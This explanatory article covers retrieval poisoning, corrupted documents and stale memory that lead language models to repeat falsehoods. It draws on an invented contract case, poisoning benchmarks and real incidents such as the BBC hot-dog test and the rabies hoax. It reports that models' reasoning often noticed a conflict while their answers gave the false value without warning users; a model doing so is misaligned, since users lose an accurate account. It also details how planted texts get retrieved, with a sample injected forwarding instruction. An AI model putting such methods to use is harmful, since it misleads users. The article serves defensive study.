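# How false source documents and memory entries corrupt language model summaries and answers

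## Faithful to the source and still false

A language model learns from a very large body of text, and its knowledge stops growing when training ends. That knowledge can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and it doesn't include yesterday's news or a company's private files. Developers therefore often give the model text to work from, such as passages from a document collection, a report to summarize, or notes from an earlier conversation. If that text is false, a model that reports it accurately tells the user something false, even if no part of the system malfunctions.

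### How a text becomes an answer, a summary or a note

Answering from a document collection is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe it as a model with fixed parameters connected to an external collection that its owners can update. A search component finds evidence for a question, and the model writes its answer from both.

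Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks anything. Software cuts each document into short pieces, or chunks, and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a developer guide from the company behind ChatGPT, gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or part of one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and ranks the chunks by how close they lie to it. A common measure, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, is cosine similarity:

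sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

Here q is the vector of the question and e is the vector of a chunk. The score reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. In OpenAI's illustration, someone searches for when we went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, though it shares no words with the query, and a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 28%. A sentence dating the landing to July 1968 would presumably score about as well as the correct one, because the score depends only on the texts being compared, not on when the landing happened.

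The software then pastes the best-ranked chunks into the prompt. The standard template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* tells the model to answer using only the provided context, to admit when it is insufficient, and to cite the documents by number. These instructions are a sensible guard against invented answers, but they also tell the model, in effect, to set aside anything from its training that conflicts with the chunks.

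In older systems, the designer fixes the order of these steps. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model chooses during the task whether to search, what to search for and how often. For example, OpenAI offers a file-search tool that the model can call before it answers. Both kinds of system add the retrieved text to the prompt.

Summarising a single document is simpler. The document goes into the prompt and the model writes a shorter version. If there is no search, the model has no second text to compare with the document.

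The third use is long-term memory, meaning text or records that a system keeps between sessions. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a loop in which the system writes notes, manages them (by merging, condensing, or deleting), and reads some of them back when a new task comes in. The notes may be plain text, vectors, or structured records, including fact stores that keep each fact as a separate entry. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for the Claude models, gives an example in which a user wants help with a customer's complaint. The model lists the files in its memory directory, opens one containing customer-service guidelines, and uses them to help with the reply.

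Users do not always ask for these notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, relied on strong cues such as an explicit instruction to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also created memories from past chats without being asked, and the 2026 version extends that process. Du points out that what any such system writes to memory shapes what it does next, so a single bad entry can affect many later steps.

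### A contract with the wrong number

An invented case shows all three uses at once. A company has a contract with a supplier that either side may end on 90 days' written notice. The signed original is in the legal department's cabinet, and the company's searchable document collection holds a copy. Somebody has changed the notice period in the copy to 30 days, but everything else matches the original.

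An employee asks the company's AI assistant how much notice is needed to end the contract. The search correctly returns the termination clause. The model answers that either party may leave on 30 days' written notice and links to the file. If the employee follows the link, the clause will match the answer word for word.

A manager asks for a one-page summary of the same contract. The summary lists prices and delivery dates, and includes the line "Termination: 30 days' written notice." At the end of the session, the assistant saves a note for later sessions that reads "Supplier contract: 30 days' notice to terminate." The note doesn't link to the file.

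Suppose the company wants the contract to end by 31 December. The signed contract requires it to give notice by 2 October. Someone relying on the assistant's answer could reasonably wait until 1 December, and would be 60 days late.

The search and the model both worked as designed. The model also had no knowledge from training to check the figure against, because the figure came from a private contract, the kind of information RAG exists to supply. On public facts, a model may already know the correct answer from training. Researchers separately measure how often models repeat a false statement (the adoption rate) and how often they do so on questions they would otherwise get right (the override rate).

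### What counts as source corruption

Source corruption occurs when a text that a model treats as evidence contains a false statement, whether someone planted it, altered it or left it there by mistake. The contract copy is a genuine document with one detail altered. A planted document would be a new one, such as a forged memo announcing that the parties had agreed to shorten the notice period. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes published attacks that insert new passages and others that edit documents already relevant to the question. Its central point is that an attacker doesn't need to change the model or the user's prompt.

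False sources often involve no attacker. A clerk may have typed 30 instead of 90, or the file may be last year's contract, which did provide for 30 days. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's saved memories tend to become incorrect or irrelevant over time. In its example, a user asked for dinner suggestions while in Singapore, went home, and later asked what was still open, only to get takeaways in Singapore. Corrections can also lag. OpenAI warns in its retrieval guide that search results may briefly include content from a deleted file.

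A forged clause, a mistyped one and an outdated one may all look the same in the prompt, because each contains the words "30 days". Sometimes there are clues, such as a date on an old contract or a conflict between a forged memo and other files. But the text doesn't show the intention behind the error, and a model that repeats one kind of error may well repeat the others. The difference matters more to the people who correct the records afterwards, because a forger may have left other documents that support the first.

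A hallucination, in the sense that matters here, is a model's departure from a sound source. People often mistakenly apply the term to errors that come from a false source as well. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article that reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary that says the regulator rejected it. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compares answers with the web pages they cite and looks for errors that can be subtler, where a claim lost a critical qualifier or was reversed. A reader can catch all these errors by opening the source, but in the contract case the source contains the same error.

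The same taxonomy also has a category called "factuality hallucination" for output that contradicts real-world knowledge, and the 30-day answer would fit it. That label describes the result correctly but points to the wrong fix, because a model that kept more strictly to its sources would still answer 30.

Models already keep to their sources most of the time. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) had annotators label 2,044 summary sentences and found hallucinations in about 6% of sentences even from models such as GPT-5, then a leading model. As that share falls, models reproduce a document's contents more exactly, including any false claims.

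Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *ToxicRAG* that conventional data poisoning changes what a model learns and so alters its parameters, whereas corrupting a document collection changes the answers without any retraining. Someone who puts 90 back into the contract copy therefore changes what the next search returns without having to retrain the model. But the correction does not automatically reach text that the system has already derived from the old copy. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory created from it, and the assistant's note about 30 days could similarly remain after the file is corrected.

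Prompt injection is the most closely related attack, but it relies on instructions. For example, a line hidden in the contract might tell the assistant to ignore the user's question and forward the file to an outside address. The altered clause makes a false statement about a notice period, in the same form as the true clauses around it, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it. Xu and colleagues similarly note that detecting injected instructions helps once a passage has reached the model, but does not by itself keep false content out of the collection. The two kinds of attack can overlap in practice. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues survey, 42 describe attacks that work mainly by getting malicious content into the system before any search takes place, and some of that content carries commands as well as, or instead of, false facts.

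### Faithfulness and truth

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, and true if it agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people judge summaries, gives automatic graders a strict definition of faithfulness, under which a sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it.

Ding and colleagues express this in logical notation. Let D be the document and s a sentence of the summary. The document supports s when s follows from D, written D ⊨ s. The sentence contradicts the document when the negation of s follows from D, written D ⊨ ¬s. If D is the altered copy, it supports the sentence "the notice period is 30 days", and the true sentence "the notice period is 90 days" contradicts it.

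Their framework assumes that the document does not contradict knowledge of the outside world. That is a fair assumption for a study of whether models keep to a text, but it means we can infer little from a good score about what happens when the text is wrong.

Faithfulness and truth can come apart in either direction. In each row below, the signed contract provides for 90 days.

| Copy in the collection | Model's answer | Faithful to the copy? | True of the signed contract? |
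|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | Yes | Yes |
| 30 days | 30 days | Yes | No |
| 30 days | 90 days | No | Yes |
| 90 days | 60 days | No | No |

The case in the third row could easily happen. The model might ignore the clause and guess from what supplier contracts usually provide, and the guess might be right. A faithfulness check would then reject the only correct answer a model could give from the altered copy, and pass the wrong answer in the second row.

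Treating agreement with a reference as factual correctness already distorts research on ordinary errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared automatic labels with a person's labels of factual correctness for 900 question–answer pairs. Many automatic graders marked correct answers as hallucinated, partly because the answers included true details missing from the short reference answers. When the researchers told grading models to judge factual correctness instead of agreement with the reference, most of the pairings they tried moved closer to the human labels.

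Even their definition of factual correctness depends on an accurate reference. It counts an answer as hallucinated if any claim in it contradicts the reference, or if any specific claim in it is untrue. If the altered contract is the reference, both answers fail, "90 days" because it contradicts the altered copy and "30 days" because it is untrue. In practice, "30 days" might well pass. The human annotators compared each answer with the reference first and could consult outside sources only where that comparison did not settle the matter. Here the comparison would seem to settle it, because "30 days" matches the altered copy.

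An answer can also be faithful and wrong for reasons other than a false source. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of assistants that answer questions about company documents, mentions responses that are only partly supported, and responses that properly acknowledge missing evidence but leave an answerable question unanswered. A low correctness score alongside a high faithfulness score is therefore a reason to check the documents, but it does not prove that one of them is corrupt.

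An accurate citation does not establish that the cited passage is true. It does not even establish that the passage produced the answer, because, as Tang and colleagues note, a model may cite a passage for something it could already have answered without it. The employee who opens the linked file will see a clause that agrees with the assistant whether the copy is sound or false. To find out which it is, she needs independent evidence that would not carry the same error if the copy were false. In this case, she has to check the legal department's cabinet.

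## How a false document reaches the model

In the contract case, the false text was already in the company's collection, and the search had only one termination clause to find. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a larger collection offers little protection against a planted document, even though it may hold millions of texts and the model reads perhaps five of them. The models tested in the paper are now well out of date, but later researchers still compare new attacks with the paper's, and its account of what a false text has to do is still useful.

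### Two conditions for a false answer

Zou and colleagues set two conditions for a false text to make a model give a particular false answer to a question. The retrieval condition is that the text must be similar enough to the question to be among the fixed number of texts that the search passes to the model. The generation condition is that the model must give the false answer when it reads the text. They checked the generation condition by giving a model the false text and no other. They reasoned that a text that misleads a model on its own is also likely to mislead it alongside others. That is plausible, but it depends on what the other texts contain.

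They then measured the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. On Natural Questions, a set of questions paired with texts from Wikipedia, they first tried texts that closely resembled the questions but contained no false answer. The search found these every time, but the attack succeeded on 3% of questions. Texts that stated the false answer but were not tailored to the search made up about half of the retrieved texts in the prompt and succeeded on 69%. Texts that both resembled the questions and stated the false answer succeeded on 97%.

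The 69% success rate required no knowledge of how search works. On HotpotQA, another question set, the same kind of plain false text succeeded every time. A text about a subject tends to resemble questions about that subject, so an ordinary false article can meet the retrieval condition without its writer trying. A document containing an honest mistake, such as a mistyped notice period, can meet it in the same way.

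Even when a false text reaches the model, it may have little effect on the answer. In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried the PoisonedRAG attack on medical questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o. All five passages in the prompt were false, but with one search method, accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 82.9%. False texts made with the researchers' own method lowered accuracy to between 37% and 52%, depending on the search method. The model's medical knowledge may explain why it resisted the first set of texts, but that knowledge did not protect it from the second.

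### Five texts among millions

Similarity search ranks texts by score and returns the top k. If the genuine texts score s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, from highest to lowest, a single false text gets into the prompt when it scores higher than sₖ. When k is 5, five false texts take all five places if each scores higher than s₁.

This rule doesn't depend on the total number of texts. For a question about notice periods, a million extra articles about football would all score far below s₅, so adding them wouldn't help keep a false text out. Only genuine texts close to the question can do that.

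Zou and colleagues tested this on three large collections. For each, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 pick a wrong answer to each question, and added five false texts per question. The search returned five texts at a time. In the main test, the attacker could not see the collection, the search software or the model. The results below are for Google's PaLM 2.

| Question set | Texts in the collection | Correct answers before the attack | Attack success rate |
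|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

Five texts are only about two in every million in the Natural Questions collection, but on average they made up 96% of what the model read in the prompt. The HotpotQA collection is almost twice as large, and the attack success rate there was slightly higher. Across all eight models in the paper, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

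The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the response mentioned it only to reject it. When they checked some results by hand, the attack success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2, so the counting method made little difference.

A more serious limitation is that there were as many false texts as the prompt had room for, so usually almost every passage in the prompt was false. These figures mostly show what happens when every passage supports the same false answer, which is a much easier case for an attacker than one false passage among four true ones.

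### What happens when there are more correct texts

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on five question sets. They then repeated the attacks after adding a medium or large number of texts containing correct answers to each collection. The table shows the results of the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions when the attacker couldn't see the search software. The retrieval score is 1 when the search returns all of the false texts and nothing else.

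| Collection | Retrieval score of the false texts | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 62% | 27% |
| Medium addition of correct texts | 0.48 | 11% | 65% |
| Large addition of correct texts | 0.19 | 3% | 89% |

The starting rate of 62% is well below the 97% in the original paper. The benchmark used a language model to grade the answers instead of matching strings, so it is safer to compare the rows of this table with each other than with the earlier results.

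Still, the two papers report very different success rates for false texts with the same retrieval score, 0.48, on the same question set. The false texts in the medium collection succeeded on only 11% of questions, while the plain false texts in the PoisonedRAG paper succeeded on 69%. A likely reason is the other passages in the prompt, which would often have contained the correct answer in the expanded collection, while many of those in the original were probably just on a related topic. Differences in models and grading could also account for some of the gap.

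Adding correct texts did not stop every attack. On Natural Questions, the success rate of an attack called CorruptRAG-AK fell from 88% with the original collection to 50% and then 20% as more correct texts were added. On MS-MARCO, it still succeeded on 44% of questions after the large addition. None of the seven defences was reliable, and methods that try to detect false texts had almost no effect on most attacks.

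Zhang and colleagues also found that systems were particularly vulnerable when they scored similarity with the plain dot product instead of cosine similarity. The dot product leaves out the division by vector length in the cosine formula, so a text with a longer vector can score higher.

Attacks succeeded much less often against systems that decide for each question whether to search, since a false text in the collection has no effect unless the system searches. This gives the agentic systems now in use only limited protection. The agents in the benchmark that relied on retrieval remained susceptible, and a system still has to search for recent or private facts.

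### The search, the model and the collection together

These tests mostly changed one part of a system at a time. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 combinations of settings on 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. They compared three search methods. BM25, an older method, ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval compares vectors. Graph-based retrieval follows connections between related documents.

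On average, graph-based retrieval lowered the attack success rate by about 14 percentage points compared with BM25, and dense retrieval lowered it by about 7. The choice of model mattered more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a rate about 17 points higher than Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and it was also less likely to decline to answer. Returning five texts instead of two made a false one about 9 points more likely to reach the prompt. Chunk size made hardly any difference within the range tested.

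Results varied widely around these averages, and the strongest interaction was between the question set and the search method. Dense and graph-based retrieval were much better at keeping false texts out on MS-MARCO than on HotpotQA, where false texts reached the prompt almost every time if the search returned five texts. To work out its risk, a company would therefore have to test its search software and model together on its own documents.

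This probably also explains why the studies seem to disagree about the effect of retrieving more texts. Pereira and colleagues found that it often made attacks more successful when the search method was weak. In the expanded collections of the 2025 benchmark, retrieving more texts brought in more false ones but didn't produce more false answers, because many correct texts were retrieved too.

The 2026 study tested only two models and one style of false passage. The passages also shared many words with the question by design, and BM25 is bound to do badly against that. The study's most practical result is that adding a clean copy of the collection as a second database lowered the attack success rate by about 4 points, while putting false texts in both copies raised it by about 6. If the company had also indexed the legal department's signed contract, the search could have returned both 30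 days and 90 days, and the assistant would at least have had the right figure.

### Who can add or change a text

All of these experiments start with the false texts already in the collection. In practice, someone has to put them there, which is harder for some collections than others.

| Collection | Who can add or change a text | What stands in the way | Other texts on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
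| Open web index | Anyone who can publish a page or edit a public site | Search ranking, spam rules, moderators | Many for popular questions, few or none for obscure ones |
| Shared company collection | Many employees, and outsiders whose files they upload | Logins and edit histories, if anyone looks at them | Often a few versions of the same file |
| Closed archive | A small number of record-keepers | Restricted access and checks before filing | Often none |

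The open web is the easiest place to plant a false document. Zou and colleagues mention false news stories, purpose-built websites and edits to Wikipedia, and they cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. In a very small test, Choi and colleagues invented a person, published a profile on LinkedIn and Wikipedia, and found that both ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, used it in their answers. A test with one invented name can't measure how often this works, but it does show that an outsider needs no access to the system itself. Choi and colleagues also point out that citations help users check an answer but also let attackers see which sites the system reads.

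Outsiders can't add documents directly to a shared company collection, but insiders can. Insiders may also upload documents that outsiders wrote. If an employee uploads a supplier's brochure, for example, the supplier has in effect added text to the collection without having access to it.

A closed archive is the hardest source to tamper with, but it can still contain a wrong document that someone filed years ago. Because an archive often holds only one record of each fact, there may be no other document in it to contradict the error.

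### Hot dogs, rabies and Google's spam policy

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested how little effort it takes to get a false claim from the open web into AI answers. He published an article on his own website that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. It cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took him 20 minutes to write. Within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

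In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said the companies told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take his title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool kept naming Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article. That article said the contest was invented, but it may still have helped the false claim in the search.

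Germain had also written a page about traffic police who were brilliant at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them, Google's AI Overview described officers who do not exist. He said he had found companies doing the same thing in earnest. In one case, the AI's information about a medical product came from a fake study that a company had put online.

DuckDuckGo's AI search feature falsely reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 25 June in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, traces the story to a coordinated campaign on the discussion site Reddit. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, wrote in August that the group behind the campaign had 46,000 followers, although it had existed only since January.

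AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false article from an outlet called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The system seems to have repeated what it found in the WKNA49 article, so for that citation, at least, the fault lay in the source, although the OECD monitor's summary attributes the answer partly to hallucination. The ABC News report made things worse because a reader who glanced at the citations would have seen a well-known news organisation. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports that the tool has since stopped presenting the story as true.

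Google changed the wording of its spam policy between these two episodes. An earlier version defined spam as web content designed to deceive users or manipulate Google's systems "in order to rank highly". The current version also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google's *Latest documentation updates* dates the change to 15 May 2026 and calls it a clarification. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* links the change to the BBC test, but also reports that Google says it was already enforcing these rules.

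The policy gives Google clear grounds to act against a page like Germain's, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT or DuckDuckGo. It prohibits manipulation, so a page that is wrong by honest mistake doesn't violate it. The new wording also doesn't show whether Google has become any better at finding pages that violate the policy.

### Questions that few pages cover

Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* noted that Google's graph of search interest in hot-dog-eating tech journalists was a flat line. This made Germain's job much easier. Nobody else had written a ranking, so even the best genuine text would have matched the question poorly, and any page on the subject could come first in the search results. Once Germain's page was in the prompt, no other page contradicted it, and the model had probably learned nothing about the subject in training.

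A well-covered question differs in all these respects. Germain's example was Plato's main ideas, which many sources describe in much the same way. He advised more caution with product recommendations, local businesses and breaking news. The benchmark with added correct texts supports him, since it changed only the amount of correct material and kept the questions and attacks the same.

Even when a person is widely covered, a search can return mainly false pages if little of the coverage bears on the question. Few people have more written about them than Trump, but before the hoax about his death from rabies, there was probably no article explaining that he had not died of it, because no one had claimed that he had. A search for the rabies story would then find mainly the pages where the hoax began.

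Chatbots seem less likely to repeat false claims that have already attracted attention. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked popular chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. The tools did "surprisingly well", according to the headline. This is evidence against the idea that AI search repeats whatever it finds. However, NewsGuard had already prepared fact-checks of these narratives, and the tools may have been able to retrieve similar corrections online.

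Corrections take time to appear. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. Some chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept repeating the error. This suggests that a new false claim is most likely to mislead chatbots before anyone has published a correction. Nobody is likely to publish a correction to a false claim about a private fact, such as the notice period in a supplier's contract.

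## When a model repeats a false source against its own knowledge

A model may have learned a public fact correctly in training and then read a false version in its prompt. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between training and prompt a knowledge conflict. The model can err by repeating a false source despite having learned the correct answer, or by keeping an old answer when the source is right.

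### Adoption and override

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, use two rates to measure the first kind of mistake:

adoption rate = (cases where the final answer gives the false statement) / (cases where the false statement reached the model)

override rate = the same fraction, counting only questions the model answers correctly without a source

The researchers asked the model each question three times without a source and counted it as one the model could answer alone if at least two answers were correct.

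Suppose a model reads false answers to 100 questions and repeats 70 of them. Its adoption rate is 70%. Without any source, it would have answered 50 of the questions correctly. It repeats the false answer to 25 of those 50, so its override rate is 50%.

The other 45 cases are harder to blame on the model. In some, the model lacked the relevant knowledge, so relying on the source was reasonable. In others, it might have given the same wrong answer without the source. For example, if a search result still names Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, a model trained while he was in office may give the same answer without it. The adoption rate counts all of these cases together, but it is still the better guide to how often users receive false answers.

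### The size of the error

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced every mention of the answer in the accompanying passage with a different answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) reports that models at that time strongly tended to answer from what they had learned in training, even when the passage contradicted it.

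Wu and colleagues found that the models of 2024 deferred much more to false sources. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a text that contained the answer. Then they changed the answer in the text by different amounts, multiplying numbers by 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with similar, fictitious or absurd ones. Bob Green, for example, might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

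One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 30 when the text gave 30, and to 45 when the text gave 45. It stayed at 20 when the text gave 3, 12 or 300.

Across the whole set, models likewise adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth. They also switched to the answer in the text less often when they were more confident in their original answer, which Wu and colleagues measured by the probability that a model assigned to the words of that answer.

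Unlike most such tests, theirs also covered cases where the text was right and the model wrong.

| Model | Text wrong, model right: repeats the text | Text right, model wrong: accepts the text | Text right, model wrong: keeps its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% | 4% |
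| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% | 6% |

The first column of figures is in effect the rate at which a false source overrode a model's own knowledge. The paper's abstract gives this rate as over 60%, but only two of the six models were above that level. The last column shows that by 2024 the opposite fault, rejecting a correct source, had become less common than accepting a false one. All six models are now old, and in the main test each read only one text, so it could not compare sources.

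### Fourteen models and three tools

The September 2026 study by Yang and colleagues tested 14 newer models as agents, which decide when to call a tool. The models were mostly smaller or cheaper ones from Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. The researchers let each tool run normally, then changed the part of its output that mattered for the answer.

For web search, the researchers used 418 questions from FreshQA, a set that labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. They used three kinds of false answer for each question. The plausible answer was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the correct one, such as Scholz for a question about the German chancellor. The unrelated answer was the answer to another question, such as "11" for the chancellor question. The third was an invented name, such as Teslan Fengrave, or an extreme number or date.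 Another model rewrote the search results to support each false answer, and the researchers discarded results that still contained the correct answer.

The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate model that reads a document and reports back. The agent had to summarise three named documents from a set of 45 scientific papers and nineteenth-century novels, and received a five-sentence summary of each but not the original text. In one version, the researchers replaced a main claim with a false one. For example, the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer design, described the Transformer as using convolution, an older technique, instead of attention. In the other, they kept the true claims and added a false one.

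The third tool ran code for 300 calculations. The agent saw the true output either multiplied or divided by 1 + p/100, and in half the problems the sign was also wrong. With p = 50, a true result of 200 became 300 or about 133, or the negative of one of these. The value of p ranged from 1 to 100 for the smaller errors and went up to 10,000 for the larger ones.

| Tool | False content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
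|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or extreme value | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Unrelated answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code | Smaller error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code | Larger error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The override rates behind these averages varied widely between models. With plausible search results, the rate was 21% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 76% for GPT-5.4 nano. With code, it was 5% for Meta's Muse Glimmer and 60% for GPT-5.4 nano, which got 94% of the calculations right when it worked alone.

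Implausible errors did less damage, as in ClashEval. Among implausible search results, models accepted made-up values about three times as often as real values that belonged to another question. An invented politician is still the right kind of answer to a question about a chancellor, and a model can't easily rule out that someone by that name took office after its training ended.

Adoption of plausible errors rose from 60% on facts that FreshQA labels as never changing to 77% on facts it labels as fast-changing, but the override rate hardly moved (54% and 56%). Most of the rise therefore seems to come from questions the models couldn't answer anyway. Without the override rate, the rise could be misread as a sign that models are more gullible about recent events. The 54% is the more troubling result, because a model has no reason to think its answer is out of date when the fact never changes.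 All 14 models could name the dog Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named the monkey Albert II after reading the altered results.

The average for code depends heavily on the choice of errors. Models adopted 56% of the smaller errors when the false result had the correct sign, but only 15% when it had the wrong sign. Without the sign errors, agents would appear to rely on code nearly as much as on search. Models also adopted false results more often for logarithms (57%), which are harder to estimate without a tool, than for addition (13%).

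The sub-agent's override rate is the least certain of the three, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 41%. Without the tool, models gave the main claim correctly only 29% of the time, so there were few correct answers to override. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, because the set included papers published after the models' training ended, and a model could sometimes guess the main claim from a title like *Zonated mechanosensing by PIEZO1 controls liver regeneration*.

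Guessing is a bigger problem in one of the follow-up tests, where agents answered multiple-choice questions about long texts using a sub-agent's report. When the report contained a single false sentence, the override rate was 92%. Each question had four options and the models scored 40% without the report, so a fair number of the correct answers that the false sentence displaced must have been lucky guesses. The adoption rate of 95% is easier to interpret, since it means that the agents, which had no access to the text itself, almost always followed the report.

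Yang and colleagues also gave plausible false search results to four more capable models, using 90 of the FreshQA questions.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 40% |
| Grok 4.6 | 49% | 35% |

These rates are lower than the averages for the 14 models, but not lower than those of Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the 14. With so few questions, the differences between the four mean little. For example, the interval around Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%.

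### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. Yang and colleagues examined this reasoning in cases where a model went on to repeat a plausible false value. They could read the full reasoning for two Qwen models from Alibaba. In the calculations, it mentioned a conflict in 88% of cases for one model and 96% for the other, and contained the correct number in 73% and 64%. With search, it mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of cases and contained the correct answer in 18% and 28%.

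So in many of these cases the model had produced the right value and then reported the wrong one. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false value warned users that something might be wrong with it. Muse Glimmer gave most of those warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5%.

The share of conflicts is probably somewhat inflated, because the label also covered remarks about rounding or formatting. For the OpenAI and Google models, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, and these were often missing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite repeated a false search answer 519 times, but only 43 of those cases had a readable summary. Of the 43 summaries, 27 mentioned a conflict, but none of the 43 answers included a warning.

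Measurements of the models' internal activity are consistent with this. In three models, a simple classifier could almost perfectly separate the correct results a model had accepted from the false ones. The false results included wrong signs and very large errors, which may have made them easy to separate. The researchers then tried to use this difference by nudging the internal activity in the direction associated with false results. In one Qwen model, a gentle nudge lowered adoption from 58% to 45% but raised accuracy only from 23% to 29%. A strong nudge reduced the model's accuracy on correct results from 100% to 10%.

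The code results may be partly due to the prompt, which told the models to use the tool to solve the problem. When six of the models received the same false numbers in a remark from the user instead, they adopted them 2% of the time, down from 40%. The same change made little difference for false search results, which the models adopted 75% of the time from the tool and 77% from the user. This may be because a model can redo a calculation but has no comparable way to work out a fact such as who the chancellor is.

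### Warnings, checks and labels

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions meant to make the model more careful, using six of the models. They asked the model to compare the tool's output with what it already knew ("compare"), to make one further check of a different kind whenever the two conflicted ("verify"), or to tell the user about conflicting evidence ("disclose"). The table gives the adoption rate for plausible errors, with accuracy on unaltered output in brackets.

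| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Disclose | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

Yang and colleagues recommend Verify because it lowered adoption with every tool and barely reduced accuracy. Their advice seems right, though an agent that follows the instruction will still repeat most plausible false search results. The test also put Verify at a disadvantage. A second query couldn't turn up the correct answer, as it sometimes would on the real web, because the researchers had altered the results of every search.

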